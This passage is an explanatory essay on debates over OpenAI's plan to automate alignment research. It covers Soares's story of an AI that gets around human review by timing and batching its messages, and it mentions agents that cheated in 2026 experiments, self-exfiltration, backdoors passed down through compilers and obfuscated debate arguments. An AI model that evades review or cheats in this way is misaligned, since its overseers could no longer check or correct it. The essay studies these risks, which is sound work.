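In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, Eli told Wentworth that researchers were already using Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. Google Search relied on BERT, a language model, and Ought, which made a GPT-3 research tool, was considering a version for searching alignment papers. Eli thought it was extremely important to keep applying AI to the research as the AI improved. These examples show that weak AI can be useful and safe, but not that it can do nearly all the research, which is what OpenAI needed.

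### Deception without a deceptive thought

Developers might hope to escape the dilemma by training a capable AI not to deceive them. If that worked, people could trust a system that would otherwise be dangerous. Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* in March 2023 after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought this had a decent chance of working. He argued that none of the published plans from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic addressed the main reason it could fail.

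Two ways that training against deception could fail were already well known. Developers might train an AI not to say deceptive things without noticing that it still planned to deceive. If they used interpretability tools to penalize deceptive thoughts, the AI might learn to have those thoughts in a form the tools couldn't read. Soares set both problems aside by imagining an AI whose training had given it internal mechanisms that shut down deceptive thoughts as they began to form.

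The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards technology for enhancing human brains. It sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory staffed by people. The story then goes like this:

1. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks it for flaws. It notices that long messages have led to delays before, and that the delays grow faster than the messages. It estimates that this message has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.
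2. The delays actually happen because operators review long messages, and they often interrupt and discard the longest ones. The developers didn't let the AI remember interruptions, so it knows only about the delays.
3. Its training stops it from considering how to avoid review. But it can still treat the delay as an ordinary technical obstacle, so it looks for patterns. It finds that delays depend on how long and how novel a message is, and on what sort of questions the operators have asked that day. Then its reasoning stalls, because it is getting too close to the forbidden subject.
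4. Another process notices the stall and tries a general technique that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into a graph, a network of points and weighted connections. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully they check messages.
5. A search of the graph finds a solution: wait for a particular weekday, and send the long request after about a dozen much smaller ones.

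The AI has found a way around human review, and none of its thoughts triggered the mechanisms meant to stop it. Those mechanisms had never operated on graphs. Extending them to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games and network routing, which use the same kind of search.

In the last part of the story, the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms to find out why it got stuck. It finds that it had all the knowledge it needed and that its reasoning fails only on certain topics. It then starts investigating this as a fault to repair.

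Soares called the story fanciful and expected the reasoning of real AI systems to be stranger and harder to read. His general point was that the deception comes from a fact about the world. If misleading the operators would help an AI reach one of its goals, then an AI that gets better at finding useful facts will have more ways to find this one. Developers can train it to avoid obvious deception with little downside, but they can't train it to stop looking at problems from new angles without making it much less intelligent.

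In a footnote, Soares described a more extreme case. An AI might decide that it isn't smart enough for a task and write another AI to do it. If it fails to copy its own restraints into the new system, it hasn't deceived anyone, so a mechanism for detecting deceptive thoughts might not respond. OpenAI wanted its AI systems to help design their successors, so those systems would have to pass on their restraints as well as obey them.

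Soares saw two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI that really wouldn't advance its goals by deceiving them, so it could consider deception and correctly reject it. Or they could keep it from ever combining its abilities in a way that revealed how useful deception was. He thought most people were aiming for the second solution without realizing how well they would have to understand the AI's mind. Developers would probably need to approve the subjects it could think about and have many skilled people review each new way it learned to generalize.

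Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised two problems with a draft. He thought most people who wanted non-deceptive AI planned to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalize deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who did propose just penalizing it, and that honest reporting might also fail to generalize as the AI became more capable. Xu also wondered why the AI would turn to graphs when something much more ordinary might get around the restraint, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

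### Could an AI want to be honest?

In the comments on *Deep Deceptiveness*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that Soares had built the failure into his example. The AI wanted to finish its project but had no desire to be honest. It only flinched from certain thoughts, so it used all its intelligence to get around that restraint. Byrnes argued that an AI with an equally strong desire to be honest would use its intelligence to look for ways its plan might mislead someone, and would be glad to find and fix them.

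Another commenter doubted that penalties would produce such a desire. Developers can reward progress on a project fairly directly, but they have no precise definition of deception, so they would probably punish a list of simple examples. As the AI came to understand itself better, it would be more likely to treat the resulting flinches as obstacles than as values. Byrnes agreed that this could happen but didn't think it was inevitable. He gave the example of an agent that values $A$ and $B$ according to

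$$U = \log A + \log B.$$

If the AI can divide one unit of effort between the two goals, it does best by spending half on each. It has no reason to abandon either goal, because $U$ falls without limit as $A$ or $B$ approaches zero. So two goals that compete for the same effort can remain stable. Byrnes didn't claim to know how to give an AI such a pair of goals, and he called training one with punishments a "really crap plan".

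A third reader pointed out that language models had learned to write poetry, though nobody can define poetry precisely either. The critic answered that mistakes about edge cases matter much less in poetry, where they lead to some odd poems, than in judging what counts as deception, where they could do serious harm.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a restraint that covered the AI's methods too. The AI would reject plans that involved deception, and also any plan to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone. He compared this AI to a business whose owners won't break certain rules. Someone proposes having a computer search for the most profitable plan and hiring contractors to carry it out without asking what it involves. The owners refuse because they recognize this as a way around the rules.

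According to one reply that is particularly relevant to OpenAI's plan, an AI finds deceptive strategies by the same kind of search that it uses to learn biology, so a strict restraint would block a lot of useful thinking. Developers could restrict only reasoning about people, but then they couldn't use the AI for most alignment research, which is largely about how AI systems might mislead people and how people could tell. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could understand deception and see that it was useful, yet still be against it. He thought avoiding deceit might be a simple enough goal for an AI to learn with careful early training, and that researchers would probably succeed if they had another 50 years. But he also found Soares's view quite plausible.

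People may not need to catch every deceptive thought if they can catch the results. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* describes evolving organisms that misled their overseer because selection favored those that kept replicating. The overseer solved the problem by watching for the specific outcome he didn't want and stopping it when it began. The operators in Soares's story could similarly review a random sample of messages, including short ones, so that the AI couldn't avoid review by choosing its timing. This method wouldn't work for an outcome they hadn't thought of or couldn't reverse.

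### Leike's limited researcher, then and now

Leike argued that an AI could be useful for alignment research without most of what would make it dangerous. The system he described in 2022 could be narrow, work without open internet access and be less than fully aligned. He and his colleagues added in OpenAI's plan that many of the research tasks involved only text or code.

Some of Wentworth's readers had similar hopes. One thought language models might become very good at understanding the world before they became agents with their own goals. That reader shared Wentworth's pessimism about using one agent to control another but still expected AI to be very useful for alignment. Another thought an assistant that only predicted text was nothing like Godzilla, since people would have designed it and could reason about what it would do.

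Chen and colleagues built their 2026 research agents from a general-purpose model, and Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs internet access. A company could still use narrower models or keep them offline, but it would have to give up some of the help it wanted. Leike was right that AI could do useful alignment work before it could cause a catastrophe, though in these experiments that work was mainly engineering and reducing known faults.

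OpenAI's observation that language models weren't agents "out of the box" applies least well to these systems, because developers now train them to act. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that it hadn't been obvious that alignment would survive this training, since some people had predicted that the training would make models agentic and deceptive. The first models trained this way gave that worry some support, though later ones did much better in audits. Soares had predicted that deception might be easy to train out of immature AI systems, so these audits would not have reassured him much. Leike himself told Transformer that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

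His claim that the system doesn't need to be fully aligned has held up better. Chen and colleagues got useful methods from agents that occasionally cheated, because they could detect the cheating and exclude those attempts. An agent that was better at hiding its cheating could be just as useful most of the time but much more dangerous to rely on.

The level $c_u$ therefore depends on how much of the research OpenAI wanted to hand over. An AI that improves a known score within limits that people set is already useful, and it can be useful well below $c_d$. But Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of the research, including much of the work of deciding what to study and designing tests for the next model. To do that, the AI has to understand how a model could deceive its developers and get past their tests. People can restrict what such an AI is allowed to do, but it can't do the research without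 that knowledge.

The danger threshold $c_d$ isn't fixed either. An AI would have to be much more capable to cause a catastrophe if it could only submit text for people to read than if it could run code on the company's computers and train its successor. Tight restrictions raise $c_d$, but they also raise $c_u$ because they slow the research. OpenAI's plan needs restrictions that raise $c_d$ more than $c_u$. That seems achievable for a research assistant whose experiments people can check, but much harder for an AI that has taken over nearly all the research.

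## Would research assistants speed up AI more than they speed up safety?

Even an assistant too weak to be dangerous itself could increase the risk from AI if it sped up the development of powerful AI more than it sped up alignment research. Leike raised this problem when he proposed the alignment MVP in March 2022. When his team did empirical alignment research, it spent most of that time on much the same work as other machine learning researchers, so by the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine learning research in general.

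### One tool for two jobs

Suppose one researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and another wants to know whether it makes the model better at mathematics. Both write code, train the model, fix bugs and look at the results, so an agent that can do this work for one can do it for the other. Both could also use an agent that reruns the code behind a published paper and confirms its results, which is the skill the benchmark CORE-Bench tests. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve on the benchmark fifteen months later.

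In 2023 Leike told Filan that he divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning experiments and tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He expected the field as a whole to automate the ordinary experiments, and he saw automating the rest as his team's job. He acknowledged that people might ask how much was left if alignment and machine learning research were so similar. He thought there was a lot, because experts still disagreed about what alignment researchers should do next, and help with those decisions could have a large effect.

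The tasks that AI can't do limit the speed-up. Suppose ordinary experiments make up 80% of alignment research and 95% of capabilities research. An AI that only does these experiments, and does them instantly, makes alignment research 5 times as fast and capabilities research 20 times as fast. These shares are invented, and the real difference may be small. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that decisions based on research taste took up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Theoretical alignment research probably needs more research taste.

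There are also reasons to think that extra labor would help alignment more. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that theorists can do some alignment research without computing power, whereas it seems harder to make AI more capable through theory alone. A good enough alignment method might also solve the problem permanently, while capabilities researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms. But capabilities researchers can check their progress against simple measures such as revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment researchers may have to rely on their own judgment and may not get another try.

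### Build a specialized tool, or restrict a general one

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* makes this objection in detail. The author asks in the subtitle whether AI research assistants will be "net-positive for AI existential risk", meaning whether they will reduce the risk more than they increase it. The author thought it highly unlikely that anyone could build an assistant that helped with alignment but not with AI research in general. The author also wanted to know how much a model trained to work on difficult interpretability problems could speed up AGI development elsewhere at OpenAI, and whether the company would use it that way.

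Leike had argued that alignment and capabilities research overlap, so advances in capabilities can help with alignment. The author agreed but thought the overlap made the problem worse, because unaligned AGI is much easier to build than aligned AGI, and most of those advances would therefore be easier to use for building AGI of any kind than for building aligned AGI. Some discoveries that alignment requires would probably also make AGI easier to build, so spreading them could make people less safe. The author granted that, depending on which alignment problems remained, a tool could do more good than harm even if it helped capabilities more than alignment, but found it hard to imagine how.

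According to the essay, OpenAI could either build an AI that helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities research, or build one that is better at capabilities research and use it only for alignment. The author thought the second option could work if OpenAI had excellent security and management, and wanted the company to say so if that was its plan. Otherwise, commercial incentives would probably lead companies to use their research tools for everything.

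The agents that reduced known faults in small models in 2026 show how hard it is to build a tool that favors alignment. They ran on a general-purpose model and did alignment research because people had given them alignment benchmarks to improve on. Someone could give the same agents mathematics benchmarks instead. A developer can favor alignment by making good benchmarks for it, but the underlying model remains useful for other research.

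To reserve a general tool for safety work, a company would have to keep its best research assistant away from the people building its next product. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler wrote that developers would instead immediately use the first truly general systems to produce the second generation. He thought Superalignment, which people were praising as a safety effort, could also be seen as a commitment by OpenAI to build and deploy automated researchers within a few years.

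### Three assumptions and a correction

In a December 2022 reply to Rob's challenge, the commenter who called OpenAI's document "just a meta-plan" listed three things it might assume about this problem: the assistants would be able to help only with alignment, OpenAI would restrict general assistants to alignment, or everyone would use them for everything but there would somehow be enough time anyway. The commenter thought all three were false. If there was enough time anyway, people could presumably solve alignment without the assistants.

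Another reader pointed out a mistake in this last step. People might fail without assistants but succeed with them, if the assistants raised the ratio of alignment to capabilities research enough. The reader added that this ratio could change a lot. If the leading companies cared about safety, they might devote a much larger share of their research to alignment just before AGI than they did in 2022.

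The commenter agreed that the claim was false as written. The revised version distinguished how much the assistants would speed up each kind of research from how well OpenAI could prevent their use in capabilities research.

| Original assumption | Revised assumption | The commenter's view of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| The assistants can help only with alignment | The assistants speed up alignment much more than capabilities | Doubtful, though arguable if people can't solve alignment unaided |
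| OpenAI restricts general assistants to alignment | The possible speed-ups are similar, but OpenAI greatly limits use for capabilities | Implausible, given the track record |
| Everyone uses the assistants, but there is enough time | Speed-ups and use are both similar, but there is enough time | People could solve alignment without the assistants |

The revision is better because OpenAI no longer needs a tool that is useless for capabilities research. But the commenter's reply to the third assumption is still too quick. Some research can't go faster however much labor people add. If $W$ is the number of years of work that AI can speed up by a factor $s$, and $d$ is the number of years that it can't shorten, the total time is

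$$T = \frac{W}{s} + d.$$

Suppose alignment needs 12 years of the first kind of work and 1 of the second, while dangerous AI needs 8 and 3. Without assistants, dangerous AI arrives after 11 years and alignment after 13. If assistants make the first kind of work ten times as fast in both fields, alignment takes 2.2 years and dangerous AI takes 3.8, so an equal speed-up lets alignment finish first.

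If the numbers are reversed, the assistants do harm. Without them, alignment would arrive after 11 years and dangerous AI after 13, but with them dangerous AI arrives first, after 2.2 years, and alignment after 3.8. The commenter's reply is correct only if the delays that AI can't shorten are about equal, or too small to change which arrives first.

### Which field has to wait?

Leike thought capabilities research would take longer to benefit. He told Filan that an AI good enough to take over much of alignment research could also look for ways to train models more efficiently. But a large pretraining run takes months, so his team could use the existing model for a few months before the company had a much more capable one. He also wasn't sure how many easy efficiency gains remained.

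*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* cited Soares for the opposite concern, that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. It didn't estimate how long those parts might take. Leike's case has probably weakened since 2023, because developers now also get large improvements from reinforcement learning after pretraining and don't have to wait for a new pretraining run for each more capable model.

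Leike also argued that if automation benefited both fields equally, alignment would gain much more because fewer people work on it. That depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities researchers still do ten times as much work as alignment researchers. If AI instead adds the equivalent of 1,000 people to each field, alignment research grows elevenfold and capabilities research only doubles. Leike's argument works in the second case, but a company would have to give AI researchers working on alignment as many chips as those working on capabilities.

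### Would it have happened anyway?

Leike first addressed this problem in his original 2022 proposal. He thought AI would very likely automate machine learning research eventually, and that the timing depended mostly on how capable the models became. If so, his team's work on an alignment MVP wouldn't change the overall pace of AI progress.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* paraphrased Leike's answer as "yes it might, but that's going to happen anyway so it's fine", and objected that he hadn't explained why it was fine. Leike was answering a narrower question, whether his team's work would make the problem worse. He could be right about that and still have no reason to think people would solve alignment in time. *Thoughts* inferred that he must believe either that aligning AI would require very few extra resources, or that OpenAI would have a large lead and the discipline to hold back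 until it had an adequate method. It considered both beliefs surprisingly optimistic.

The reply is reasonable for an alignment team that can't control the rest of the company. It's weaker for OpenAI as a whole, which was training some of the most capable models in the world and so couldn't be as sure that the outcome would be the same whatever it did. OpenAI could still have argued that competitors would quickly take its place, but that would have required an estimate of how far behind they were, which Leike didn't give.

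In the discussion of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a reader asked why a safety team should spend resources on automating research if that would happen anyway. The team could study interpretability while machine learning researchers automated their own work. If those researchers wouldn't do this well enough, the reader argued, a safety team that did it for them would be speeding up capabilities. Leike's later distinction between the two kinds of task answers much of this objection, since his team would leave ordinary experiments to others and automate the work that only alignment researchers needed.

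But Leike didn't expect this to guarantee that alignment got help first. In December 2022 he wrote that his team wanted to focus on tasks especially useful for alignment, but that alignment research might speed up only a little before AI automated machine learning research. The commenter who had compared AI assistance to Google Docs was negative about the whole project if both fields got the tools equally. That commenter thought progress in AI depended heavily on new concepts, not just on larger models. An assistant that helped researchers find such a concept, for example a replacement for the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), could bring dangerous AI closer.

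### Moving chips to alignment

Leike also replied in December 2022 that automation would let a company move computing power between capabilities and alignment. If its alignment methods were inadequate, it could put more computing power into improving them. He wrote that "additional resources are much easier to request" than an end to work that colleagues were excited about.

This reply addresses the objection more directly, because a company with a fixed number of chips can give alignment more only by taking them from other work. If it raises alignment's share from 10% to 50%, alignment gets five times as much computing power and everything else gets 44% less. But this happens only if someone decides to move the chips. If OpenAI instead bought more chips whenever alignment researchers asked for them, alignment research would grow without slowing capabilities research.

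A commenter on *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* suggested a pessimistic explanation for Leike's approach, without fully believing it. Perhaps most people at OpenAI weren't very concerned about alignment, and the alignment team had little influence over how fast the company moved. The team could still develop ways to automate alignment research, so that OpenAI could do a lot of it quickly if an alarming incident changed people's minds. The commenter thought this plan was bad but might be among the best available to someone in that position. Someone replied that if the team lacked the support to get particular projects stopped, that was a reason to be even more pessimistic about OpenAI.

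A company with a lead could get a great deal of alignment research done by moving its chips to that work. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a simple model in which a cautious coalition stays some months ahead of its competitors. When further progress would create a significant risk of an AI takeover, the coalition stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment. In the model, 100 tokens (short pieces of text) from the coalition's AI produce as much progress as one second of a human researcher's work.

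At that rate, chips that generate a million tokens per second do the work of 10,000 researchers working around the clock. A three-month lead gives the coalition about 2,500 years of alignment research, and a one-week lead gives it fewer than 200. The essay notes that a real coalition would probably become more careful gradually, which could use up part of its lead before it stopped. Still, the model shows that Leike's reply holds only if a company has a lead and is willing to give it up.

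The chips may also become useful for alignment too late. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that AI that could turn twice as many GPUs into almost twice as much alignment research would arrive very close to the end of the race, so people shouldn't rely on it much in their plans. Before then, a company could move chips to alignment but would still need people to do much of the research.

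Leike told Filan that a very rapid increase in AI capability was reasonably likely. To keep up, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. Even one thousand years of work in a week is the output of about 52,000 people. To match that, a team of 52 would have to become a thousand times as productive, which, according to *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, requires automating 99.9% of its tasks. An AI able to do that could probably do most capabilities research too, so the outcome would depend heavily on which kind of research the company assigned it.

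### What companies reported in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI said it would build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes the goal as an "automated AI researcher". The essay on OpenAI's plan had called the tool an AI research assistant for much the same reason, since nobody expected it to be useful only for alignment.

OpenAI announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated research intern. This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduced an OpenAI chart showing growth in every category of research activity since the start of the year. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human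 intervention.

OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a day on an experiment that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. The figure also combines alignment and capabilities research, so it can't show which gained more.

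Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. The same is true of whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. To find out, a company would have to measure both speed-ups in the same way.

In Leike's informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, but he didn't give a matching figure for the company's capabilities teams. If capabilities managers had been willing to give up 40%, that would have implied that the tools made their remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive, compared with at most 1.3 times for alignment, and the critics would have had some evidence that capabilities gained more. A figure of only 5% would have favored Leike.

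The companies' leaders didn't assume that alignment would keep up. When OpenAI published its September statement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning of growing dangers from faster AI progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development so that alignment research and society could keep up, according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

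Leike had become more worried about time as well. In January 2026 he wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research and that capabilities might soon improve much faster, perhaps leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence. He still expected automated engineering to make alignment researchers far more productive. Pachocki's and Anthropic's statements fit his old view that one team can't do much about the overall pace, but they are harder to reconcile with treating that pace as fixed, since both thought AI developers could slow down if enough of them agreed to.

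## What did critics say about Superalignment, and how did Leike answer?

OpenAI gave its plan a budget and a deadline when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Many critics praised the effort but expected the method to fail. Zvi Mowshowitz made this case at the greatest length in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, and Leike replied to many of his points in a comment under the essay. Leike also answered questions on Twitter and LessWrong, and gave long podcast interviews to Filan and to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that covers AI risk.

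### Praise for the commitment

Mowshowitz called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He gave OpenAI's introduction an A+, largely because the company had stated flatly that existing alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence. He also liked its promises to revise its research priorities as it learned more and to share the results with other developers. Liron Shapira, a technology investor, noted that OpenAI didn't have to set a standard it could be accused of missing. Jeffrey Ladish, who had doubted in an earlier essay that OpenAI's research assistants would reduce risk overall, became slightly more favorable.

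The press mostly reported the plan without examining it. TIME described the team as part of "one of the most ambitious alignment efforts yet". Reuters interviewed a critic, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, for a report that Inquirer published as *ChatGPT-maker says it is doubling down on preventing AI from 'going rogue'*. Leahy called the plan fundamentally flawed because the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety.

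Academics outside the alignment community had less to say about the method. *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'* (Capelouto, 2023), published by the news site Semafor on the day of the announcement, collected two academic views from articles about AI risk in general. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued that talk of future superintelligence distracts people from regulating existing AI. Nir Eisikovits, who directs an ethics center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, thought AI was unlikely to end human life but could erode abilities that people consider essential to being human. OpenAI had justified the project by warning of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", so both objections concern its choice of problem, not whether an automated researcher could solve it.

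People who took the problem seriously disagreed about how much the pledge revealed about OpenAI's intentions. Ladish considered it a strong signal. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that companies need to steer their models better to sell them, so the spending might make commercial sense anyway. He was willing to bet that the team would work only on things that soon proved economically useful. Leike told them that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful immediately, but most of it, including interpretability and generalization, probably wouldn't be. Habryka said he was glad to hear this but did not yet trust OpenAI's culture enough to take Leike at his word.

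A skeptical listener asked through Wiblin whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities by more than its investment in alignment. Leike said the 20% was a share of all the computing power that OpenAI had or had already ordered. He thought people should compare it with earlier spending on alignment, which it exceeded by much more than a factor of three. That comparison shows how serious the commitment was by the field's standards, but it doesn't answer the listener's question. Leike also said that OpenAI had set the computing power aside for the problem, not necessarily for his team, and that another team might use much of it to scale up Superalignment's methods. He told Filan that Superalignment had about 20 people and that he didn't expect it to exceed 100 within the four years.

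A LessWrong reader expressed a common mix of feelings about the plan. Their opinion of OpenAI had been rising all year, and they thought it might be the best of all the companies that could have been racing to build dangerous AI. But they also thought a company whose concern for safety wasn't real would publish exactly this plan.

### What "human-level" means when skills are uneven

Mowshowitz's first response to the goal of a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher was "Oh no." He thought such a system would be an AGI, or close to one, and equally good at capabilities research. In his view, OpenAI would have to build a system strong enough to help but weak enough to align, which was a narrow range, and it might not notice if it overshot. He also wasn't sure a human-level system could exist, because AI systems are so much better at some things than others.

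Leahy told Reuters that people must solve alignment before they build human-level intelligence. Leike answered on Twitter that alignment isn't all or nothing, and that making a human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point. His main question was now how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level.

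Leike replied to Mowshowitz that language models were moving through the range of human ability fairly slowly. He said GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others on many short tasks, and overall about as capable as a well-read undergraduate. He thought researchers could use scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with size and training, to prepare for when models became useful for alignment research. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for this research, if they were sufficiently aligned.

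When Filan asked about uneven skills, Leike said the term "human-level" mattered less than which skills a system had. He didn't find a model especially frightening for knowing more facts than any person, but he thought it would be dangerous if it could lie coherently, break through security to copy itself elsewhere on the internet, or persuade an engineer to copy it. He called this copying self-exfiltration, and proposed measuring each model's dangerous skills and comparing them with how much it helped with alignment research.

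This replaces a vague term with two things researchers can test. It doesn't guarantee that models become useful before they become dangerous, and Leike said the order in which skills appear was an empirical question. Filan pointed out that the order might be unfavorable because a good alignment researcher needs to be creative, plan toward a goal and think hard about how AI systems go wrong, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself.

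Leike thought a useful system would not need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and then combine the results. It would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens. Filan replied that this was hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the research, because deciding what to do next requires someone to keep the whole project in mind. Leike said people could describe the larger goal in the prompt. In training, they could judge immediately whether a suggested direction looked good, instead of waiting years to see whether it had worked.

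He supported this with OpenAI's recent work on mathematics, where rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution worked better than rewarding the final answer. But he said it was very unclear whether rewarding steps would keep up with training on final results in the long run. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models for longer tasks, so the systems that became useful are less like Leike's collection of small tasks than he hoped.

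AI's abilities have been uneven in much the way he described. In the 2026 experiment with unpublished NeurIPS questions, AI agents managed the engineering but did poorly at the judgment calls. Engineering has had a period in which AI is useful and people can still supervise it. There is much less evidence of such a period for decisions about what to study, which Leike's team was supposed to automate.

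Leike's reply didn't address one of Mowshowitz's objections to OpenAI's stated goal. In 2022 Leike had given a theorem-proving program as an example of a safe and useful system. The program searches for a proof of a formal statement or a counterexample to it, and a simple checker confirms the result. Mowshowitz agreed that such a program would help and might be safe, but he asked why, in that case, OpenAI described its goal as a human-level researcher. A theorem prover has no obvious place on a scale of human intelligence, and it doesn't relieve the shortage of people who can decide which theorems matter.

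LessWrong readers disagreed about whether a powerful AI should be used for alignment research at all. One preferred MIRI's idea of a pivotal act, carried out by an AI that was superhuman only in some kinds of engineering, because such an AI could largely ignore deception and people's blind spots. Another replied that an AI could surpass all existing alignment research at roughly human level, but would have to be vastly superhuman to invent technology powerful enough to stop everyone else. If that's right, OpenAI's proposal gives the AI a worse subject to work on but requires a much less capable AI.

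### Aligning only the next model

Mowshowitz compared the later steps of the plan to a game of telephone. If system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each has to align something smarter than itself and may pass on its predecessor's flaws along with new ones. He thought OpenAI was wrong to settle for good-enough alignment at human level, since that would make sense only if someone could recover the lost alignment later.

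Leike repeated that people only had to align an AI about as smart as they were, which could then work on aligning smarter systems. He argued that if the smartest people could solve that problem, an equally smart AI should be able to as well, and that if they couldn't, no plan that relied on human researchers would work either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that he didn't know how to align a superintelligence and that perhaps nobody alive could find a way, but that aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem.

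Leike compared the approach to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Writing a modern compiler directly in machine code would be impractical, so programmers first wrote a very simple one that way, then used it to build a better one written mostly in the new language, and so on. The process isn't circular because each version only has to be good enough to produce the next.

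The compiler comparison answers the charge of circularity, but a compiler can also pass on a fault that nobody sees. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler with a hidden backdoor can copy that backdoor into every later compiler built with it, even if the source code is clean. Mowshowitz was worried about something close to this.

Leike thought the telephone comparison was wrong about who would be aligning whom. If B suggests a new technique and people use it to train C, people are still the ones aligning C. They could also use the technique to retrain B. For example, if a model trained with RLHF suggests an improvement to RLHF that greatly reduces false statements, its developers can use the improved method on the same model and regain some of the lost alignment. This works as long as people can judge the technique for themselves. If they accept it because B or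 its assistants say it works, C's alignment depends on B's.

A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Let $m_n$ be the amount of misalignment in generation $n$, let $r$ be the fraction that carries over to the next generation, and let $e$ be the amount each generation adds:

$$m_{n+1} = r\,m_n + e.$$

If each generation adds new misalignment $e$ and multiplies what it inherits by $r$, total misalignment levels off at $e/(1-r)$ when $r$ is below 1. Starting from zero, with $e=1$ and $r=0.5$, it never exceeds 2. If each generation instead makes inherited flaws worse, with $r=1.2$, misalignment reaches about 26 after ten generations and keeps growing. Mowshowitz expected things to get worse at each step by default. Leike expected better techniques to correct more misalignment than each handover added.

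A LessWrong reader complained that Mowshowitz had written as if nobody had explained how alignment could recover. Some researchers think an AI that starts close enough to the right values will help its developers correct the remaining errors, which amounts to saying $r$ is below 1. Another reader thought a misaligned model would lie only about particular things that people found hard to check, so they could still get useful work from it. A human-level model would also struggle to coordinate its lies across many copies. Mowshowitz described alignment as too "squishy" to behave like a mathematical property, and nobody has measured anything like $r$ over several generations of models.

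Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed using debate between AIs for alignment, said in a June 2026 interview that AI companies' plans might work. According to Tom Reed's summary of the interview, Irving thought there was still no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman.

### Arguments too long to check

On LessWrong, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised a known problem with scalable oversight. In debate, one such method, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. A dishonest AI can produce an obfuscated argument, one so long that nobody can find its flaw with a reasonable amount of work. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If the honest AI can't tell which, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Dai had the impression that this problem had made researchers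 less interested in debate and related methods, and asked whether OpenAI still planned to rely on them.

Leike confirmed that it did. He expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align a human-level automated researcher, with help from generalization research, interpretability and adversarial testing. He couldn't see why the obfuscated arguments problem had changed so many minds, because he thought there had never been a good reason to believe that these methods would scale indefinitely. He didn't expect the problem to be a serious obstacle for some time in alignment research tasks, which he cared about most.

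Paul Christiano, who had developed a related method called iterated distillation and amplification, largely agreed. He doubted that debate or his own method would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign yet that such arguments were a practical problem for systems modestly better than people.

Leike conceded that the method has a limit but argued that the plan could succeed before reaching it. Mowshowitz thought this helped explain why OpenAI was aiming for human level. Leike did not say how anyone would know that a system was approaching the limit. This matters because an argument with an undiscovered flaw looks the same as a sound one.

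Leike had a partial answer for flaws that an AI plants deliberately. In the Filan interview, he argued that if a model hid malicious code in a program, a copy of the model would presumably know that such code could be there. Researchers could then compare the flaws a model recognizes with the flaws it describes, as in the critiques experiment. If the gap was small, he would be more confident that no flaws were going undetected.

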